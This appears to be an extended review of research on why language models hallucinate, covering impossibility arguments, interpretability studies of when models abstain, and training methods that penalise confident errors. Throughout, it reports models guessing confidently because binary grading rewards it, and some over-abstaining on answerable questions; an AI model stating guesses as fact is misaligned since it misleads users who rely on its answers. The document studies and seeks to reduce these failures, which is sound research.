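The generator succeeds by making cautious choices. Suppose the candidates are the whole numbers, the even numbers and the multiples of four, and the opponent has revealed 4, 8 and 16. The number 6 might be invalid, but 12 is valid whichever candidate is right. With infinitely many candidates, the generator may have to keep moving to smaller sets forever. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare its early invalid strings to hallucination and its later narrowness to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a few kinds of output.

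Kalavasis and colleagues prove that a loss of breadth is often unavoidable. In their version, the generator learns from random examples of valid strings, which stand for true statements. It is consistent if, after enough examples, it can produce only valid strings. It has breadth if it can produce every valid string it has not already seen. If no learner could identify the language from among the candidates, no generator of the kind they study can have both properties. If one did, someone could identify the language by testing which strings it can produce, which contradicts the assumption.

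The theorem covers every generator that writes one token at a time, including a language model that uses a code interpreter. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, independently reached similar negative results.

Both requirements are extreme. Kalavasis and colleagues note that a program that only outputs "I am a language model" is consistent, and the theorem does not rule out the many systems between that program and one that can state every truth and no falsehood. Relaxing breadth slightly does not help, because a generator whose set of possible outputs eventually stops changing cannot succeed even if it may omit a finite number of valid strings. But Kalavasis and colleagues leave open how much breadth a generator must lose at a given rate of hallucination. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* overstates their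 result by describing it as proof that reducing hallucination below a critical threshold requires a drastic loss of diversity.

The loss depends on how we measure breadth. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, discuss two measures. One ranks the strings of a language, for instance by importance, and takes the share of the first *n* that the generator produces as *n* grows. By this measure, a generator can guarantee as much breadth without being given the language as with it. A generator that eventually becomes valid can always guarantee a half. Even one given the language from the start could not guarantee more, because the opponent reveals strings as fast as the generator produces them and can take about half.

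The other measure requires good coverage in every sufficiently large region of the language, so covering some topics or styles well doesn't compensate for neglecting another. For some lists of candidate languages, the coverage that can be guaranteed by this measure is zero, so a valid generator can have broad coverage overall and still leave large gaps. If strings have positions in two or more dimensions, as they do when models represent text as vectors, the best generator for one language may have to do worse on another. Kleinberg and Wei conclude that a designer must decide which possible languages to favour.

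The conflict disappears if the generator also sees invalid strings, labelled as such. A learner that sees only valid strings and has guessed too large a language never sees a counterexample. With both kinds of example, it can discard wrong candidate languages until it reaches the right one. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that human feedback in post-training can supply the invalid examples. This gives a theoretical reason to expect post-training to help, but the proof assumes an endless supply of correctly labelled strings, and real feedback covers very few of the possible falsehoods.

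### When a model's components disagree

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, looks inside the model for an obstacle to removing hallucination. The paper treats inference as an auction in which the model's components, each with partial knowledge, bid to influence the answer. Ideally, the components would report their knowledge truthfully, and every component with relevant knowledge would take part. The combined answer would be the best their knowledge allows and would carry no more confidence than they supplied.

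Karpowicz proves that no method of combining the components can achieve all four when the components compete over a relevant fact that they all hold. The proof uses a theorem from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies rules for groups whose members have private information.

Another version treats the components as forecasters and requires only that two of them assign different probabilities to the token that actually occurs. Suppose they assign it 90% and 10%, and the model averages these to 50%. Under the usual logarithmic penalty, the combined forecast gets a penalty of 0.69, while the separate forecasts get 1.20 on average. The combination does better than its parts do on average, and the theorem is about surpluses of this kind. There would be no surplus if both components had assigned 50%.

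Karpowicz also derives a gap for the transformer, the network design that most language models use. This gap is always positive, but its size depends on how the analyst divides the model into components, a choice that doesn't affect the model's output.

"Hallucination" in these theorems therefore means excess confidence, which can accompany a true answer. Karpowicz says the theorems do not prove that every model or every query must fail, or that the output is false.

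In the paper's own example, the model can answer without hallucinating. A user asks about the outcome of talks between two countries. The model has information that the talks took place and that one country wanted a trade agreement, but none about the result. It could invent a deal that cut tariffs by 15%, or it could report the information it has and state that it has none about the outcome. Karpowicz's only complaint about the second answer is that users may find it irritating and unsatisfying, which may well tempt developers to reward invention but does not make the honest answer impossible.

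### The open world

*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (Bowen Xu, 2025) makes a more philosophical argument. Bowen Xu, a different Xu from the one who made the diagonal argument, rejects that argument for three reasons. First, not every error is a hallucination. Second, real inputs have a limited length, so a training set could in principle contain all of them. Third, a question can have many correct answers, and "I don't know" should not simply count as a wrong one.

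Xu's own case for inevitability depends on the difference between a closed world and an open one. In a closed world, the cases a model meets in use resemble its training data, and more data can reduce errors. In an open world, the future may differ from the past and new kinds of task may appear. Xu illustrates this with Bertrand Russell's turkey, which is fed at the same time every day and concludes that it always will be, but is eventually slaughtered. He also cites the "No Free Lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method is better than another unless we assume something about the cases it will face.

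He distinguishes false memorisation, where a model contradicts facts in its training data, from false generalisation, where it wrongly extends a pattern to a new case. Developers can correct false memorisation because the training data are finite, but they cannot rule out false generalisation, because no finite set of past cases guarantees what the next one will be like.

He thinks saying "I don't know" to every new question would not solve the problem, because we expect a system told that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x to work out 1 × 2. Training a second model to detect errors would not solve it either, since the detector also has to generalise and will make mistakes on unfamiliar cases.

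Xu is right that a system which learns from experience cannot be certain about new cases. But it does not have to present every generalisation as a fact. A model can work out 1 × 2, decline to give a stranger's birthday, and describe other answers as only likely. A turkey that has been fed every day so far could truthfully say so without predicting that it will be fed tomorrow. A detector that sometimes fails can still catch most errors. The argument rules out a guarantee against errors, but it does not show how often a careful model would state something false.

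### People, databases and search engines

These arguments all apply to far more than language models. Any system with a computable answer to every input, including a database, can occupy a row in the diagonal table. Even the fixed-list system of Kalai and colleagues "hallucinates" by the strict definition, because "I don't know" differs from the answer in the invented world. The arguments also apply to a person if a computer could in principle reproduce that person's answers.

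Xu and colleagues say that their theorem does not apply to a model with access to external knowledge, because it gets information about f from outside its training examples. This is correct if the external source always reflects the truth, since the proof then cannot change the correct answers without also changing what the model reads. But a model joined to a fixed database is still a computable function, so the theorem still applies to it. The exemption requires a source that is always right, and connecting a search engine does not provide one.

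The breadth theorem already covers a model with a code interpreter, because a larger program could simulate the model and the interpreter together. A search engine that reliably exposed false statements would be different, because it would in effect supply the negative examples that remove the conflict. Kleinberg and Mullainathan see a similar pattern in people who join a community and learn its speech. Newcomers are too adventurous at first and make mistakes, then become increasingly conservative in what they say over the years.

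Karpowicz borrows from a theory about groups, so a committee that pools its members' knowledge can face the same conflict as the components of a model. External documents help in a limited way. Under certain conditions, a program can check whether an answer follows from the documents, but an answer that passes may still be false because the documents may be wrong.

Bowen Xu accepts that people make the same errors as models. His example of false memorisation is the widespread belief that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s. A traditional database avoids false generalisation because it does not generalise. A search engine can supply published facts, but a model still has to interpret them correctly.

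An argument that applies equally to people and databases cannot explain why a chatbot invents a dissertation title when a librarian would look it up or admit not knowing. The difference must come from something more specific, such as what the model learned and which answers its training rewarded.

### Which meaning of "inherent" each argument supports

| Argument | Main assumptions | Meaning supported |
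|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues: diagonal argument | One correct output per input, in a world built to contradict the model | Existence of errors, in some possible world |
| Kalavasis and colleagues: breadth | Only valid examples, and candidates that a learner cannot tell apart | Existence of errors, if the generator must cover every valid string |
| Karpowicz: combining knowledge | Components that compete or disagree, and a chosen way of accounting for confidence | None directly, since the excess confidence can accompany a true answer |
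| Bowen Xu: open world | A future that may differ from the past, and a system that must generalise | Existence of errors, argued informally |

None of these arguments gives a minimum error rate for the questions people actually ask, and none supports the no-remedy claim. The forced-rate claim still rests on the bound for calibrated base models. For a general assistant, the practical question is how many correct answers it must withhold to avoid stating falsehoods. That depends on whether it can tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

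## Can a model tell what it does not know?

Abstention can be a fix in the model itself only if something inside the model differs between questions it would answer correctly and those it would get wrong. Researchers have looked for such a signal by comparing models' confidence with their accuracy and by examining their internal activity. They have found one, but it is imperfect, and models often answer even when it indicates that they are likely to be wrong.

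### Confidence before and after post-training

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 was less well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after post-training than before, although post-training made it more factual.

A model's confidence is easy to measure on multiple-choice questions because each answer is a single letter. In free writing, a model can word the same answer in different ways, such as "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) therefore sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the confidence is 70%.

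The researchers ran more than 650 tests on trivia and mathematics, with models from half a billion to about 70 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including the smallest. The explanation resembles Kalai and colleagues' argument about δ. Pretraining should find any easy adjustment that lowers the loss, such as making the most probable answer slightly less probable where the model is overconfident. To make that adjustment, the model needs some estimate, before it writes the first word, of how likely its answer is to mean Paris, but it needs no information about whether Paris is correct.

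Many of the post-trained models were overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model. The version trained to imitate sample conversations stayed fairly well calibrated, but the version then trained on preferences between answers did not. This fits their theory, because imitation uses the same kind of loss as pretraining and preference training does not. Step-by-step reasoning also worsened calibration in mathematics, because a model cannot predict its answer before it has worked it out. On grade-school problems, base models that reasoned were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but many of the 50 attempts gave a different answer.

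The chat format may contribute to overconfidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that chat models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. One can also ask a model to state its confidence in words. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that these statements are better calibrated than a chat model's token probabilities, but they also tend to be overconfident, perhaps because the model imitates how people express certainty.

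Post-training does not seem to destroy a model's information about how likely it is to be right. *BaseCal* (2026) uses the base model as a guide to recover better-calibrated confidence from a post-trained model's hidden states, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. *BAS* (2026) corrects the confidence that models report on SimpleQA by checking, on a separate set of questions, how often answers at each level of confidence were right. This typically reduces the calibration error from 60–90% to a few per cent.

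Such a correction may not help a model abstain. Suppose a model is right on 10% of questions and always reports 95% confidence. Replacing 95% with 10% makes it perfectly calibrated, but we still can't tell which answers to trust. To know when to abstain, a model needs higher confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones, and the method in *BAS* never moves a less confident answer above a more confident one. The method is also applied from outside the model, which makes it a guardrail.

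### Familiar and unfamiliar names

A more direct approach is to look for the signal inside the model. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked small open models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They used sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into many distinct patterns, to find patterns that occur almost only with known names or almost only with unknown ones. In one of Google's Gemma 2 models, one pattern was active for "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another for "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

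These patterns affect whether the model answers. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name pattern in the chat version of the smallest Gemma 2 model, it declined almost every question about unknown names, and even a question about a famous basketball player. When they removed the pattern from the weights, refusals became much rarer. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1. The researchers had found the patterns in the base model, so pretraining appears to create them and post-training appears to connect them to refusals. That is encouraging for a fix in the model, because post-training would not have to create the patterns.

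In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a fuller mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. They mapped how features, patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a concept, strengthen or suppress one another. When they gave Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text to continue, it wrote "Pickleball", but when they asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, it replied that it could find no definitive record of him.

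In a chat, a group of "can't answer" features appears to be active by default, and an unfamiliar name makes them more active. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features and let the model reply "Basketball". To test this, the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin. Haiku then named a seemingly random sport, such as chess.

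The same mechanism can fail without any intervention. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. When asked for a paper by the less well-known Josh Batson, it declined without intervention. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's plain-language account of the work, explains that such errors can occur when the model recognises a name but knows little else about the person.

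A familiar name is therefore a poor guide to whether a model has learned a particular fact about the person. A similar cause may explain why chatbots invented titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation, since his name is on many published papers, but Lindsey and colleagues did not study those chatbots.

Their account of Haiku is also incomplete. Activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, and the interventions that worked had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. So the Karpathy case shows one way a hallucination can arise, but we don't know how many arise this way.

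### Why models answer unanswerable questions

A model can also detect a problem with a question and answer anyway. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) examines questions about invented places, such as the capital of "Norlandia". One direction in the model's internal activity perfectly separated fake names from real ones, but activity along it made the model less likely to produce the words that begin a refusal. A much larger part of the activity came mainly from a tendency to copy the fake name into the answer.

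Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the components that determine whether a model answers or abstains. They tested ten open chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. Half of the questions were unanswerable, either because nobody knows the answer or because the accompanying text lacked the necessary information. For each question, they compared the model's highest score for an opening word that begins an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", with its highest score for any other opening word. In 97.6% of cases, the higher score correctly predicted whether the full response would answer or abstain.

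In about 81% of random pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the models leaned more towards answering the answerable one. But they still answered many of the unanswerable questions.

Nguyen and colleagues looked for the components responsible by attaching an adjustable gate to each candidate component and training the gates to improve the model's decisions. They applied pressure to open all the gates, and separately to close them all. The components whose gates resisted form the circuit, which is typically about 5% of the network's components. Components that promote answering tend to act in earlier layers than those that promote abstaining, which act when the model is already heavily biased towards an answer.

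The researchers then amplified the abstention components. The averages for the ten models were:

| Strength of the abstention components | Unanswerable questions answered |
|---|---|
| Normal | 29.6% |
| 3 times | 19.7% |
| 10 times | 26.4% |
| 100 times | 26.5% |

Tripling their strength therefore removed a third of the false answers, but it also increased the share of answerable questions that the models declined, from 32.0% to 41.5%. The overall share of wrong decisions hardly changed, from 30.8% to 30.6%. The models became more cautious about every question without getting better at telling answerable questions from the rest.

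Stronger amplification undid most of the gain. At 100 times the normal strength, eight of the ten models returned to within about two percentage points of their original rates. Only the two Gemma models' rates continued to fall, from 43.3% to 31.7% for the smaller and from 27.9% to 11.9% for the larger. Nguyen and colleagues explain that each layer rescales its input, so a component amplified this much outweighs everything else the model has computed. What remains is often too weak to make the model abstain. By contrast, amplifying the answering components 100 times almost eliminated unnecessary abstentions.

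The circuit clearly influences whether a model answers or abstains, but its two kinds of component do not always have the effects their names suggest. Removing the abstention components made four of the ten models abstain more often, and removing the answering components usually led to more answers.

The models also hold more information than they use. The researchers trained a small separate network to predict from the circuit's activity whether the model should answer. It was right 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the models alone, and unnecessary abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. By these figures, the models would still answer about 24.5% of the unanswerable questions, so most of the gain came from fewer unnecessary abstentions. The separate network is a guardrail, but further training might teach a model to use the same information without it.

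The tested models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, although the separate network also helped two models with 27 and 35 billion parameters. A bigger limitation is that the study does not cover wrong answers to answerable questions. For example, a question about a stranger's birthday has a correct answer even if the model never learned it. Detecting that a model never learned a fact may be harder than detecting that a passage lacks the information needed to answer.

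### Facts that a model stores but cannot recall

So far "unknown" has meant that the model gave wrong answers or that no answer existed. But when a model answers wrongly, the fact may still be stored in its weights. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) at Google Research and the Technion in Israel tried to separate facts a model never stored from facts it stored but could not recall.

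The researchers took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and wrote ten questions or tasks for each. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question about it. They counted the fact as encoded if the model was right more than half the time on either task. They counted it as known if the model was right more than half the time on each of four questions asked without the passage. For the Oasis fact, two of these asked where the band first played and two asked which band first played at the Boardwalk. They tested 13 models and collected eight responses to every item from each model, both with and without reasoning.

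Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without reasoning, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts. With reasoning, they failed to recall only 11% to 12%. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not recall directly, but it helped with at most about 20% of the facts that the model had not encoded. None of the questions required several steps, so Calderon and colleagues think that reasoning mainly helps a model find a stored fact.

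The two definitions exaggerate the gap, because a fact counts as encoded after one success and as unknown after one failed question. The passage could also help a model guess, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable facts. But some gap remains even on direct questions alone, where GPT-5 without reasoning missed about 17% of the facts it had encoded.

The difference between encoding a fact and recalling it is clearest for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. Without reasoning, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the popular pages but only 63.3% from the obscure ones. Reversed questions were also harder than direct ones for nearly all the models, but they were no harder in multiple-choice form, where the models could often recognise an answer they could not produce.

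When large models make errors about well-documented facts, the cause is mostly failure to recall the facts rather than missing knowledge. Recall failures made up more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors. Missing knowledge explains much more of the error in small models. Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters had failed to encode 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the version with 27 billion. Missing knowledge may also explain errors about facts that are rarer than anything on Wikipedia. The minimum error rate for base models depends on facts that are absent from the training data, which a model cannot recall however much it reasons.

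The findings offer another explanation for invented references. Kalai and Vempala suggested that models may lack the capacity to store so many titles, but a model may also have stored a title that it cannot retrieve. If so, reasoning could sometimes recover the title, although DeepSeek-R1 reasoned about Kalai's dissertation and still answered incorrectly.

A model that declined to answer whenever direct recall failed would withhold many answers it could have found with more reasoning. A useful signal for deciding when to abstain would predict whether the model can recall the fact when asked this particular question, and how much reasoning that would take. Calderon and colleagues did not test for such a signal, and they excluded abstentions when calculating accuracy.

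### Confident errors

Some errors may give no warning. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hallucinations with no basis in what a model has learned from those that follow a misleading association in its training data. In the second case, the model's hidden states resemble those of correct recall. The study concludes that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it learned, true or not. Haiku's attribution of a paper to Karpathy looks like the second kind of error, since both he and that paper are closely associated with deep learning.

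A model can be confidently wrong about something it knows. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) documents such errors and finds that existing methods for reducing hallucination have little effect on them. *HACK* (2025) isolates them by checking that a model consistently answers a question correctly, then looking for prompts with the same meaning that make it give a wrong answer with high certainty.

A well-calibrated model can still make these errors. Even with perfect calibration, one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence is wrong, and nobody can tell which one from the confidence alone. Asking the question again exposes an invented birthday because the answer keeps changing, but it does not expose a misconception that the model repeats every time. Correcting the misconception takes better data or a source outside the model.

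## Can training stop a model from guessing?

Models often answer even when their internal activity indicates that they are likely to be wrong. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score their answers. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess never scores less than "I don't know" and sometimes scores more.

On a test that gives one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model that has never read a person's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point if it names a random date, and no chance if it abstains. The same reasoning applies to any question. Whatever a test-taker believes, some answer has a chance of being right, so giving that answer has an expected score above zero. If two models know the same things, the one that guesses when unsure will therefore outrank the one that abstains.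 Students take exams with the same rules, but they learn outside school that inventing birthdays is embarrassing. Kalai and colleagues think that language models, by contrast, are always in the position of taking an exam.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten popular benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but under its instructions "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination. In three of the nine, a language model marks the answers, so a wrong guess may occasionally earn the point.

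Kalai and colleagues claim that benchmarks contribute to hallucinations indirectly, because developers build models to score well on them. *RL-ARC* (2026) notes that when developers train a model to reason, the standard reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Unlike a benchmark score, this reward adjusts the model's weights, so it directly teaches the model to guess.

### Marking with a confidence threshold

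Kalai and colleagues propose adding a sentence to each test question. It tells the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, the expected score of an answer is:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. One that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and should abstain. At exactly 75%, the two choices are equal. (The 2025 paper prints the penalty for this threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

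| Threshold | Penalty for an error | Expected score if 60% sure | If 80% sure | If 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (right-or-wrong marking) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

Exams have long penalised wrong answers, including several Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. Hallucination researchers have used such penalties too, mostly in specialised tests and without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues want questions to state a confidence threshold, including in the main benchmarks, such as SWE-bench, which tests software repairs. If the threshold is unstated, heavier penalties favour more cautious models, so laboratories could keep arguing about which penalty is fair. If it is stated, the best policy at any threshold is to answer when the chance of being right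 exceeds it and abstain otherwise. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. Testers can check for it by comparing the model's answers at different thresholds, without requiring the model to report a number.

The ranking of OpenAI's two small models on SimpleQA depends on how wrong answers are scored. The older o4-mini (24% right, 75% wrong) beats gpt-5-thinking-mini (22% right, 26% wrong) on accuracy alone, but any penalty above about 0.04 points per error reverses the order. With a penalty of 1, o4-mini would score −51 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4. With a penalty of 3, they would score −201 and −56. All four scores are worse than the zero a program would get by always answering "I don't know", although it's a little unfair to apply a penalty that the models' instructions didn't mention. The two models also differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't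 show which change in training produced the difference.

### Showing the model examples of "I don't know"

One way to train a model to abstain is to have it imitate examples of abstaining. R-Tuning, a 2024 method, finds questions that a model cannot answer and trains it to respond to them by admitting that it doesn't know. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared their own method with a version of R-Tuning. They sampled 256 answers from the model for each training question and, if all 256 were wrong, replaced the correct answer in the training data with "I don't know". A question kept its correct answer if even one sample was right, so the training still encouraged the model to answer some questions that it nearly always got wrong.

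They tested two small open models, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, on four sets of factual questions. These are the closed-book averages, in per cent:

| Training | Qwen: right | Qwen: wrong | Qwen: abstained | Llama: right | Llama: wrong | Llama: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| Imitating correct answers | 21.3 | 78.7 | 0.0 | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0.0 |
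| Imitating correct answers and "I don't know" | 9.8 | 11.3 | 78.9 | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| Reward that ranks abstention above error | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |

Training the two models to imitate correct answers made both worse. Every training example was an answer, so the models stopped abstaining altogether, and they did not become more accurate. Kalai and colleagues cite a related finding by Gekhman and others that training a model on facts new to it can reduce hallucination at first and increase it later.

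Adding "I don't know" to the examples reduced false answers much more effectively, but Qwen also lost more than half of its correct answers. Llama lost over a third of its correct answers and still got a third of all questions wrong.

### Rewarding abstention above error

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own responses rather than from an answer to copy. It writes several responses to the same question, a checker gives each one a reward, and training makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely. Wei and colleagues give +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong, which is equivalent to marking with a 50% confidence threshold.

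Suppose the model writes two responses, an abstention and an invented answer. Under a right-or-wrong reward, both get −1. Neither is better than the average, so the model learns nothing from the pair. Under the three-level reward, the abstention gets 0 and the invented answer gets −1, so training makes abstention more likely. If one of the responses is correct, the average rises and an abstention may fall below it, which would make abstention less likely. Wei and colleagues found that, during training, abstention became more common on questions where every attempt to answer had failed and less common where at least one had succeeded.

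As the incentive argument predicts, the right-or-wrong reward raised accuracy in both models and almost eliminated abstention, but it also raised the share of wrong answers by about ten percentage points. The three-level reward cut Llama's wrong answers from 53.1% to 20.5% and lowered its accuracy by only about one point. If Llama had abstained on the same number of additional questions at random, it would have answered about 19% of questions correctly instead of 31%, so it had learned something about when to abstain. The models worked without search or documents, so this is a fix in the model itself.

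The training still lowered Qwen's accuracy by four points, or about a sixth of its correct answers. Its accuracy was ten points lower than with the right-or-wrong reward, which a developer chasing benchmark scores would prefer. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the four sets, Qwen abstained on 91% of the questions after training, and its correct answers fell from 7.9% to 3.6%. When the trained models did answer, they were still wrong about 40% of the time. A heavier penalty might lower that figure, but it would presumably reduce correct answers further.

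### Rewarding honest confidence

Training can also teach a model to report its confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues at MIT train a model to reason about a question, then give an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between *q* and that 1 or 0. This squared difference is the Brier score, devised in 1950 for judging forecasts.

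A correct answer given with 90% confidence therefore earns 1 − 0.1² = 0.99, and a wrong one earns −0.9² = −0.81. If the model has a 60% chance of being right, its expected reward is 0.36 if it reports 60% and only about 0.24 if it reports 95%. In general, reporting the true chance *p* gives an expected reward of *p*², more than any other report would give. Since *p*² grows with *p*, the model also earns more by finding answers that are more likely to be right.

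The model can't raise its expected reward by giving answers that are certainly wrong and reporting zero confidence in them. Such answers earn zero, while an honest attempt has an expected reward of *p*², which is above zero whenever the attempt has any chance of being right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that this depends on the Brier penalty having a maximum. The logarithmic penalty, which also favours honest reports, has none. With that penalty, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so the model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer and earn zero.

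Under this reward, a model never gains by withholding an answer, so it will still guess a stranger's birthday, ideally with a stated confidence near zero. Showing the reader that number keeps a wrong guess from being presented as true, but a product that shows only the answer turns the guess back into a hallucination.

Calibration learned in training may not carry over to new subjects. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with a Brier reward on two sets of trivia questions. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 42 to 16 percentage points on questions of the same type, but barely changed on school mathematics, going from 32 to 33. The training did help the model rank its mathematical answers. The chance that a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 54%, barely better than a coin toss, to 67%. On trivia it rose from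 52% to 83%.

*RL-ARC*, from October 2026, extends the approach by also using the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning. Its stated aim is to improve calibration without giving up much accuracy.

### Training against a separate checker

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared training the model with training a separate component to check its answers. They tested Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on short factual questions without search. Each question came with a threshold *t*, and the model had to answer briefly or write "IDK". A correct answer scored 1 − *t*, a mistake scored −*t* and an abstention scored 0. This is the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues multiplied by 1 − *t*, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining in exactly the same cases.

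For the first approach, they used reinforcement learning to train the model on 504 questions from TriviaQA, a trivia collection. The four variants differed in how many responses the training compared at once, whether each question appeared with several thresholds, and whether the penalty changed with the threshold. They ran each variant three times, with thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%.

The second approach left the original model unchanged and trained a selector, an adapted copy of the model that estimates how likely a proposed answer is to be correct. The selector was trained on 8,000 of the original model's answers, each labelled right or wrong. The system shows an answer only if the estimate is above the threshold. The selector is a guardrail, because the model behind it still produces the same false answers. An alternative that needed fewer resources was to ask the original model whether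 its own answer was true, then adjust its confidence using 500 further questions.

They then tested everything at thresholds of 65% and 85%, which the reinforcement learning had not used. The questions were 2,000 new ones from TriviaQA and 500 from NQ-Open, a different collection. The scores are points per hundred questions:

| Method | TriviaQA: answered | Wrong among answers | Score | NQ-Open: answered | Wrong among answers | Score |
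|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −14.12 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −27.86 |
| Best reinforcement-learning variant | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.91 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −2.25 |
| Original model with adjusted confidence filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +2.42 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −3.08 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +4.25 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −1.20 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

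On TriviaQA, the best reinforcement-learning variant reduced false answers from about 34 per hundred questions to 6, but it also reduced correct answers from about 45 to 21.5. The selector did better on both counts, with about 4.5 false answers and 26 correct ones. It also gave far more correct answers than the simple filter, with about the same number of false ones. The variant with a fixed penalty gave more correct answers than the selector, about 32, but also more false ones, about 14. Even the simple filter, which needed no change to the weights, scored higher than all four trained variants.

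None of the differences between the variants was reliable, and each changed sign from one run to another. An earlier round of the same project supports penalising errors more clearly. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-14B scored almost 17 points higher per hundred questions after training with a penalty than after training with a right-or-wrong reward.

No method did better on NQ-Open than always abstaining. The selector ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well there, but its estimates came from TriviaQA and were too optimistic for the new questions. The Brier reward had the same weakness in mathematics. The weakness is serious because users' questions do not come from the developer's training set.

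Raising the threshold also had little effect on how often the trained models answered. When it rose from 65% to 85%, the share of TriviaQA questions answered fell by only two percentage points, both for the best variant and for the variant whose penalty had never changed. With the selector, the share fell from about 41% to 21%. Terven and colleagues attribute the trained models' small change partly to how training compares each response with the others in its group. If every response in the group is an answer, a higher threshold lowers all their rewards by the same amount, so the comparison doesn't change. The model can learn from the threshold only when a group contains both answers and abstentions. Behavioural calibration would probably need training data or methods that produce such mixed groups more often.

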